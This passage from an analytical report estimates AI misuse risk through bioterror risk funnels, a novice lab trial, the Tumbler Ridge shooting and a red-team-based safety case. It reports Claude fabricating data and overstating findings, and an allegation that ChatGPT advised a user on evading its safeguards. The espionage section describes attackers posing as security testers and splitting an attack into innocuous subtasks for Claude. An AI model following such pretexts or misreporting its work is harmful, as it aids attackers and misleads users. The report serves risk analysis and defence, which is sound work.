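| Have the skill, or could acquire it with help | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Have the money and somewhere to work | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Would keep going for a year | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |

The result is 0.2 people, or an 18% chance that the service has at least one such user, if users are independent.

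If the next 100 million users had the same mix of traits, the expected number would double. But people who want help with an attack look for it, so they may already be using the service, while the newcomers mostly want help with homework and emails. In that case, the risk depends on how many people are both determined and nearly capable, and the total number of users is a poor guide to it.

An AI system can change some stages much more than others. It may do little to make people want to kill, but it could help more of those who already want to acquire the skill, or shorten the work so that fewer give up. If it tripled the share of people who pass each of these two stages, the number who pass every stage would rise ninefold.

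### Why average rates are not enough

Each share after the first applies only to the people who passed the earlier stages. Each trait's share among all users would be much easier to measure, but multiplying those shares is correct only if the traits are independent.

In the example, 1,000 people have the intent. If one user in 100 has the skill and the two traits are independent, ten people have both. If people with the intent are ten times as likely as others to have the skill, about 100 people have both, and if they are a tenth as likely, one person does. If we know only how common each trait is, the number of people with both could be anywhere from zero to 1,000.

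Ordinary surveys can't settle this, because both traits are so rare that the tenfold increase corresponds to a correlation coefficient of only about 0.003 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

Skill in biology and the desire to cause harm could be positively or negatively correlated. Skilled people often have careers and families to lose, and people prone to violence may lack the patience for years of study. But someone who wants to cause an epidemic has a reason to learn biology, and a person who already has the skill is more likely to think the plan worth trying. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, was a government scientist.

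### An estimate by level of training

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives estimates for such a funnel. It covers only epidemics started by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

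Righetti divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups by education. The last column in the table below multiplies his rounded estimates.

| Group | People | Would try in a year | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Both, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 0.3 per million | 20% | 0.009 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 per million | 1% | 0.006 |
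| Others | 200 million | 0.01 per million | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| All | 220 million | 0.012 per million | 0.2% | 0.017 |

Worldwide, between two and three people a year would try, but someone with the laboratory skill would try only about once in 60 years. More than half of that risk comes from biologists, who make up less than 0.1% of the population.

The biologists are both the most able and the most likely to try, so multiplying 220 million by the averages in the bottom row gives about 0.005, less than a third of the correct 0.017.

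By the same figures, even a very large group may add few capable attackers. At the rates for the third group, 1.2 billion people, as many as use ChatGPT each week, would include about 12 who try in a year and 0.012 who both try and have the skill. That is only slightly more than the 0.009 from 150,000 specialists. Even 0.012 is an overestimate, because Righetti's rates are for people who could afford the equipment.

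These inputs are judgements, however. Righetti describes the evidence as weak on both laboratory success and the wish to cause an epidemic, and notes that experts disagree about them. The table may reflect informed opinion about specialists more than how specialists behave.

### Whom AI would help most

Righetti then imagines a future AI system that is a good laboratory coach and helps people plan an attack. To count as a good coach, it would have to add ten percentage points, in a randomised trial, to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza.

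| Group | Could make a virus, before | With the imagined AI | Both try and have the skill per year, before | With the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The biologists gain the most in percentage points, 20 compared with 10 for the graduates, but the graduates have the largest relative increase, elevenfold. Righetti also assumes that people in the two less trained groups become twice as likely to try. The graduates then account for about 70% of the total because they far outnumber the biologists and are far more able than the third group.

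The assumption that AI helps graduates this much is debatable. People with some training benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Fully trained biologists could benefit even more for the same reason, or they might need AI least because they already know most of the answers. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that compares all three groups.

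Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, after allowing for plans that fail outside the laboratory and viruses that do not spread. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

Sotos's formula converts the yearly chances into the median wait for the first such event. The rows below cover different harms, because Sotos's events would end civilisation and Righetti's would kill more than 10,000 people.

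| Estimate | People able | Yearly chance per able person | Yearly chance of the event | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos, a million hospital staff | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 690 years |
| Sotos, 10,000 researchers | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 690 years |
| Righetti, current risk | 89,000 | 1 in 59 million | 0.15% | 460 years |
| Righetti, with the imagined AI | 981,000 | 1 in 93 million | 1.05% | 66 years |

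In Righetti's estimates, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because the newcomers are less likely to try than the biologists. Using Sotos's formula with a constant *P* would therefore overstate the increase, and counting only the biologists would miss most of the new risk.

The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the first three rows. Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to almost 13% a year, which means a median wait of about 460 years at the low end and about five years at the high end.

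### How many give up

A would-be attacker may have to work for months. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how many would persist, with ordinary projects such as diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those who work for at least one month, he estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years.

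Doubling the time needed therefore halves the number of people who finish. The experts and forecasters expected people to give up even faster, with only about 1% lasting two years. The plots may overstate how long people persist, because they come from public reports, which can leave out people who quietly gave up after a few weeks.

If an AI system cut the work from a year to three months, four times as many people would keep going long enough to finish, even if it made nobody more likely to succeed at any single step. Righetti also concludes that helping only the most determined people would have a limited effect. To raise graduates' overall success rate substantially, AI would have to help those who now stop after three to six months.

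### Concentration in crime and false news

Would-be bioterrorists are too rare to count, but researchers have measured how unevenly other harmful behaviour is spread. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) matched 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 to court records from 1973 to 2004.

| Violent convictions per person | People | Share of the population | Share of violent convictions |
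|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 million | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The 1% of people with at least three convictions, 24,342 in all, accounted for 63.2% of the total. If everyone had been equally prone to violence, only about 350 people would have had that many by chance, given the average rate of about one conviction per ten people.

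Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found even stronger concentration among 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. In that group, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news, apparently without using automated accounts.

Part of this concentration arises because some people post more than others. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues also report that 11,199 people, or 1.7% of the panel, shared 80% of the political news that was not fake. By this measure, the sharing of fake news was about five times as concentrated as the sharing of other political news.

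Both studies show that an average rate can be wrong for almost everyone. In Sweden, people averaged 0.1 violent convictions each, but 96% had none and a few had dozens.

Neither study shows how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack. Assaulting someone or sharing a false story takes no rare skill or long preparation, and one person can do either many times. A single attack by one person might be enough to start an epidemic. Someone with 80 convictions adds far more to the number of violent crimes than someone with one conviction, but the risk of a catastrophe depends on how many people could succeed even once.

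The Swedish figures leave out sexual offences and first-generation immigrants. They also count convictions, which may be concentrated among fewer people than crimes are if the police watch known offenders more closely.

Repeated offences also give the authorities a warning that they may not get from a bioterrorist. But the warning often comes late. If Sweden had stopped every offender after a second conviction, it would have prevented only 42% of the convictions in the study.

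The Swedish data give a hint about the correlation between intent and skill. About 8% of people with three or more violent convictions had left compulsory school without a grade in at least one subject, compared with 1% of a matched group with no violent convictions. The people most likely to commit ordinary violence were therefore less likely to have finished their schooling. But they also had high rates of drug and alcohol problems and often began offending in their teens, so they may have little in common with a person who spends a year secretly planning an epidemic.

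### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can directly measure one part of the funnel, the effect of AI on skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman, Righetti and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

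From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions, roughly a month of full-time work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial did not test their safeguards.

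The main result was that four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

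People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or making success up to about 2.6 times as likely. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

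The trial also provides a rough check on Righetti's threshold. On the three central tasks, the difference between the groups is compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. The models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have fallen short of the ten-point rise he describes. But in his test, graduates have three months for one continuous project, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants did separate and partly simplified tasks. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

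### Why the average misses the person who matters

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is so well suited to the work that AI would turn certain failure into certain success. A group of 77 people would have only a 0.8% chance of including one of them. Even if the trial had been large enough to include many of them, AI would have raised the average success rate by only 0.01 percentage points. But a population of 100 million would include 10,000 of them.

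AI can also have a large effect at the top of the ability range even when its average effect is small. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and AI raises everyone's by half a standard deviation.

| Difficulty of the task | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the trial | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 times |
| Much harder | 0.01% | 0.06% | 6.4 times |

The first row is just within the range the trial could not rule out. The same improvement would multiply the number of people who can do the much harder task by more than six. The bell curve is only an assumption, and the effect could go the other way if AI mainly helped with the early steps that talented people manage anyway.

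The trial found signs of such early help. The AI group ordered their first materials sooner, but they didn't ask for the right ones more often. The models also frequently gave wrong details for the hardest planning task. More time with the models did not lead to better results on the cell-growing task. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of biology benefited more from AI. They could check this only for the cell-growing task, and they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. The trial therefore can't show how much AI would help a graduate with a year in a laboratory, who matters more in Righetti's estimates than a complete beginner.

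The participants also had different motives from attackers. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. An attacker would have no such schedule and would also have to hide the work, find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not require. A few attackers might be far more determined than any paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

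A larger trial of the same kind would narrow the interval around the average but would still include few people from the tail. To learn about them, researchers would have to recruit people who already have some of the necessary skills and compare their progress with and without AI. To estimate the yearly risk, they would also need to know how many such people would try and how often. The safety case discussed later uses this information as an input.

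Even with good answers to these questions, a provider would not know whom to stop. In Righetti's scenario, about one of the 20 million graduates would try to make a virus with the AI's help each year. The others include the students and researchers who have the best reasons to ask a chatbot about biology.

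## Finding the rare dangerous user: an espionage group and a mass shooting

To find one dangerous person among millions of harmless users, a provider has to look at what each actor does over days or months. In two recent incidents, this helped providers find dangerous users but did not prevent all the harm. Anthropic noticed a group of hackers because of their sustained activity, but only after some of their attacks had succeeded. OpenAI banned a user more than seven months before she killed eight people, but did not tell the police.

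### Thirty targets, one attacker

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

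The hackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

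Each task looked legitimate on its own. A grader who checked one request at a time would therefore have counted most of the answers as harmless, and the failure rate per query would hardly have changed. Even perfect grading might not have made the group stand out. If it had sent 100,000 requests in a month to a service that answers a billion, and a grader had marked every answer as a failure, the share of safe answers would have fallen by only 0.01 percentage points. (Anthropic gives no total, but reports thousands of requests at the peak, at a rate of several operations per second.)

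But the group got into 10 to 20% of the organisations it targeted, if "a handful" means three to six.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A long series of requests can reveal an attacker even when no single request does. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request. If each request is independent evidence, an attacker is about 1,000 times as likely to send ten of them, and about a million times as likely to send twenty. In practice the evidence builds up more slowly, because an honest security tester may also probe a single network for hours.

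Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. By then, the group had apparently given other teams its access to some victims' systems, and banning the group from Claude could not remove that access.

Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic didn't name the victims, say how many accounts it banned, or publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses that other security teams could look for in their own records. It inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which only Anthropic could see. It also has a commercial interest in the story, because the report recommends using AI for cyber defence, which the company sells.

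Not all of the 80 to 90% of the work that Claude did was useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. As in the jailbreak experiments, a model can carry out many more requests than actually help the attacker.

### A banned account in Tumbler Ridge

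On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to DW.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, staff then reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but they did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before contacting the police.

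Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI's detection system had therefore picked out the right person from hundreds of millions of users. But after the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered this account only after her name became public.

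O'Leary writes that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for police referrals some months before the letter. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

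By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the defendants asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all of them. They argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot and that they had no duty to warn the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible.

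OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that the user had sent an average of about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 but only about three a day from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Looking for sustained activity, the sign that exposed GTG-1002, works less well in a case like this, where the user became less active as the attack approached.

It is not yet clear how much ChatGPT helped her. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* article alleging that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers a later allegation that it helped her with weapons accessories. If these reports are accurate, at least some of the answers may have meaningfully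 helped her, and the case would involve a failure of the model's safeguards as well as the decision not to call the police.

More of the evidence may soon be public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She ordered the parties to file largely uncensored versions of the lawsuits by 8 December, leaving out instructions for making weapons. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* reports that in September the police investigation was still active and the coroner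 had announced an inquest.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so a referral would have added to what they knew, but they might not have acted on it. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in October 2026 authorities also charged a 30-year-old from Washington State in connection with the shooting. There may therefore have been warning signs outside ChatGPT too.

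### 120 people among 1.2 billion

An attacker's account is easy to identify after the attack, but beforehand it is one of many that look alarming, and most of the others belong to harmless people.

Suppose one in ten million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 120 people, is planning serious violence, and an automated detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of everyone else. The detector would find 119 of the 120, but it would also flag about 120,000 harmless people, so about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

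Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Let *b* be the share of users who are dangerous (the base rate), *s* the share of dangerous users the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When dangerous users are this rare, the chance that a flag is right is close to *bs*/*f*. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would therefore barely change that chance, while cutting *f* to a tenth would multiply it by ten. A lower base rate makes a flag less likely to be right. Righetti's rates for people with little training implied about 12 would-be makers of an epidemic virus among 1.2 billion people. With the same detector, only one flag in 10,000 would be right.

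A second stage of review can improve these odds, as the table below shows with invented rates. Staff read the flagged conversations and keep 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones on the list. The last row adds a rule that users stay on the list only if they have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Of the users left after the staff review, 10% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones meet this rule.

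| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Chance that a person on the list is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Automated detector | 119 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Staff review | 107 | 1,200 | 1 in 12 |
| Strict rule for referral | 11 | 12 | about 1 in 2 |

Under the strict rule, about half of the people referred to the police are dangerous, but 109 of the 120 dangerous users are never referred. If the provider instead refers everyone who remains after staff review, the police learn of 96 more dangerous users and 1,188 more harmless ones. The additional referrals therefore include about 12 harmless users for each dangerous one. OpenAI made a similar change when it loosened its criteria, although the real ratio may be very different.

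### What a second look costs

If each review takes half an hour, the 120,000 reviews from one pass through the user base take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 33 people. That seems affordable for a company with more than a billion users. If the detector checked everyone again each week and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 6.2 million different people over a year, and the company would need about 1,700 reviewers. The detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, so the real number of people would be lower.

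The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Staff would read the private conversations of about 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous person the detector caught. Some would be writing crime novels, and others would be describing violent thoughts that frighten them and that they have told no one else about.

As with layers of filters, the improvement from one in 1,000 to one in 12 also depends on the reviewers' mistakes being independent of the detector's. The same things may well alarm a reviewer who reads the same words. If a tenth of the falsely flagged people have written something that would worry any reader, and the reviewers clear 99% of the rest, about 13,000 harmless people remain on the list instead of 1,200. Only about one person in 120 on the list is then dangerous.

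Information from outside the conversation is more likely to be independent. Police may know about earlier threats, visits to a home or access to guns, which a chatbot company normally can't see. Suppose that half of the dangerous users on the list after staff review are already known to the police, compared with 1% of the harmless ones. A police check would then narrow the 1,307 names to about 54 dangerous people and 12 harmless ones. It would miss the other half of the dangerous users, and the company would have to give the police the names of 1,200 harmless people.

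### What a count of bans measures

The number of banned accounts, which a provider can publish to show that it acts against dangerous users, measures neither attempts nor harm. OpenAI's ban in June 2025 added one to its total, just as a ban for a single forbidden request would have. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts after the group had broken into several organisations, but the count would be the same if Anthropic had stopped the group before its first intrusion.

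Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts in one six-month period and 20,000 in the next. Misuse may have doubled while the provider caught the same share of it, or misuse may have stayed the same while the provider caught twice the share. The provider may also have adopted a stricter rule and banned thousands of harmless people. One actor may hold several accounts, so per-account figures can understate how persistently that actor keeps trying.

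The number of successful appeals gives some idea of how many bans were mistakes, but many wrongly banned people may open a new account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. A count of police referrals is also of limited use without their outcomes. In the invented example, the looser criteria produce 1,307 referrals and the strict rule produces 23, but how many of those people were dangerous can't be worked out from either number. More useful measures would be how many harmful requests people made before a ban, how many banned users came back, and how often the police found a referral worth pursuing.

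Threat reports provide details that counts leave out. The GTG-1002 report describes the group's methods and roughly how many organisations it attacked. Anthropic has continued to publish such reports, and Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*. But a threat report can cover only groups that the company has noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

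### Should companies report more users to the police?

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reports to the police (Fortune, 2026). Such a rule would take the decision away from a company that might want to avoid bad publicity or the cost of more reviews. It could also make companies' referral figures easier to compare.

Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that if a company keeps its threshold private, the public can't tell whether the system works. The invented detector illustrates the first concern. If it sent its flags straight to the police, they would receive about 120,000 reports on harmless people, along with reports on 119 dangerous ones. Officers who found nothing in the first few hundred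 might stop taking the reports seriously.

Wider reporting could also drive away people who need help. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them may also have violent thoughts. If they expect the police to visit, they may say nothing or move to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Would-be attackers could do the same, and the most careful ones might do so first.

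The lawsuits raise the same question by comparing OpenAI to a therapist. Under California law, psychotherapists can have a duty to protect other people from a dangerous patient, and one plaintiff argues that OpenAI had such a duty. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists. A therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions before deciding, while a company starts with a list of accounts that is almost entirely false alarms. But this is a weaker argument for treating the two differently once trained staff have read a particular account and discussed whether to call the police, because by then the chance that the user is dangerous may be far higher than one in 1,000.

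Canada's Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in September 2026, would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have procedures for conversations about violence or self-harm. According to Bruno, they would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to criminal law as well, but Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough.

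### Should users have to prove who they are?

The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account supports the case for identity checks. OpenAI found it after the attacker's name became public. With a verified name on both accounts, the company might have connected them months earlier, and it would have known whom to report. Identity checks also make other figures more reliable, because a provider can count people instead of accounts.

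But checking every user would affect 1.2 billion people to identify 120. If 1% of them lacked the right documents or refused to show them, 12 million people would lose access. The company would also hold a record linking people's names to their most private questions, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. People who ask a chatbot about abuse, illness or suicide may do so because they can stay anonymous.

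The checks might also be least effective against the best-resourced attackers. A state-sponsored group can probably obtain false or stolen identities, while a teenager acting alone may find that harder. But a check only establishes who someone is, so the attacker in Tumbler Ridge could have passed one under her own name before her first ban.

A provider could instead require identification only from people whose accounts its systems have flagged, or from those who want access to the most dangerous capabilities. In the invented example, checking only flagged accounts would cover about 120,000 people instead of 1.2 billion. This would make it harder for a banned person to return only if the provider also flagged the new account, which OpenAI's system failed to do in this case.

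## A safety case that adds up misuse attempts over a year

Refusals, filters, bans and identity checks all slow attackers down, though bans and identity checks may not stop a determined one. How much harm this delay prevents in a year depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how long each is willing to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this. Its method is probably the fullest public attempt to turn tests of a model's safeguards into one figure for expected yearly harm.

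A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. In this example, the broad claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a threshold, *T*, to the expected amount of some large-scale harm, such as deaths per year. The developer is imaginary, but its safeguards resemble those of real companies. They include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and daily updates that close known gaps.

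To support the top claim, the developer must show that the assistant can substantially increase the harm only by helping novices along one particular route, that the safeguards keep this increase below *T*, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The yearly figure therefore leaves out trained biologists, who accounted for more than half of the current risk in Righetti's estimates by level of training. The developer would need other evidence that the assistant adds little to the danger they pose.

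### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

Experts first write a list of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. The developer then pays a red team to attack the safeguards and try to get useful answers to these requests. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results give an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many hours the tester needed to get answers to one request, ten requests and so on.

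When a tester would have lost their account, the developer tells them and adds time to their score rather than banning them, because a ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester gets ten answers in 30 hours and triggers two bans that would each take 20 hours to get around, the curve shows ten answers after 70 hours.

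In the capture formula from the section on the Brighton bomb, a ban ended the attacker's attempts for good. Here a ban only delays them, which fits a service where people can come back under a new name. Modelling a ban as a delay fits less well if the provider reports someone to the police and they go to prison.

The safety case requires the testers to be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them for success and making sure they own no shares in the company. But even if the testers are more skilled on average, a few of the thousands of novices may be better at jailbreaking than any of the testers. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release.

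### From lost time to expected harm

An attempt, in this safety case, means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. (Elsewhere an attempt has meant a single request.) The calculation needs four estimates, which come mainly from experts:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the average damage if an attempt succeeds
- f_T(t), the distribution of the time *t* that people invest before they stop (the subscript stands for time, not for the threshold)
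- p(t), the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds.

The expected yearly harm, *R*, is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, accounting for how long different people keep trying. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that number by *D* gives the expected damage.

The success curve p(t) has three versions: p_none if the developer doesn't release the assistant, p_pre if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and p_post if it releases the assistant with them. Experts estimate p_none from what they know of the route to harm, and p_pre with the help of tests of the model's abilities. The evasion-cost curve then converts p_pre into p_post through the rule

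p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

*Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. E(*r*) is the extra time needed to get answers to those *r* requests despite the safeguards. For example, at two requests a day, a novice would make 120 requests in two months. If the safeguards add four months, the novice has the same chance of success after six months as they would have had after two months without them.

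Clymer and colleagues define uplift, the assistant's contribution, as the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant. Their printed formula for the harm without the assistant contains p_pre, almost certainly by mistake, since by their definitions it should contain p_none. Safeguards can only slow people down, so p_post is never higher than p_pre. With the formula as printed, uplift could therefore never be positive, and every assistant would pass.

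### A thousand attempts

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year. Most give up after a month, and a few continue for two years. The safeguards add four months for anyone who persists.

| Time invested | Attempts | Chance of success, no safeguards | Expected successes | Chance of success, with safeguards | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | about 0 | about 0 |
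| 2 years | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.029% | 0.29 | 0.015% | 0.15 |

The ten most persistent people account for 69% of the expected successes without safeguards and practically all of them with safeguards. The safeguards stop 90 of the 100 people who had any chance but only halve the risk, because the other ten still have 20 months for useful work.

The average length of an attempt would be misleading. It is about 1.7 months, so a developer who compared it with the four months lost to safeguards might wrongly conclude that nobody would get through.

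Making the safeguards even stronger still helps, but by less. If the chance of success rises by about 0.1 percentage points for each month of useful work after the sixth, raising the evasion time from four months to eight would lower the expected successes from 0.15 to 0.11. This reduction of 0.04 is smaller than the 0.14 from the first four months of evasion time.

Evasion time also differs between people, which is why E(r) is a random variable in the model. Suppose half the people find a working jailbreak immediately and the other half need eight months, so the average is still four months. Half of the six-month group would then keep their 0.1% chance, and the total would be 0.20 instead of 0.15. A developer who used only the testers' average time in the formula would miss a quarter of the risk.

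The top claim is about the harm the assistant adds, so the developer has to subtract the harm that would happen anyway. If the ten most persistent people would each have a 1% chance of success without the assistant and nobody else would have any, the baseline is 0.10 successes a year. The assistant adds 0.19 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. The safeguards therefore prevent about three-quarters of the added risk, but only about half of the total risk. If a success would kill 10,000 people on average, the remaining 0.05 corresponds to 500 expected deaths a year, which is the figure to compare with *T*.

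The rule for p_post has a flaw when safeguards are very strong. With 12 months of evasion time, the ten people would each have a 0.7% chance, which is less than the 1% they would have had without the assistant. The formula then gives an uplift of −0.03, as if the assistant protected the public by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste a year this way, but others would soon give up on the assistant and work without it. Using the higher of p_none and p_post for each amount of time would be safer.

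The baseline also depends on what other companies offer. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, p_none rises and the first developer's uplift falls, even though the public is in more danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses this by considering both the risk Anthropic's models add to that from other companies and the risk there would be if every company had similar models and practices.

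### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Without this adjustment, most could make the estimate too low.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A few answers are enough for some harms | Too low |
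| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | The assistant or a well-known jailbreak attracts more people | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | People share jailbreaks | Average may still be right, but very bad years are likelier |
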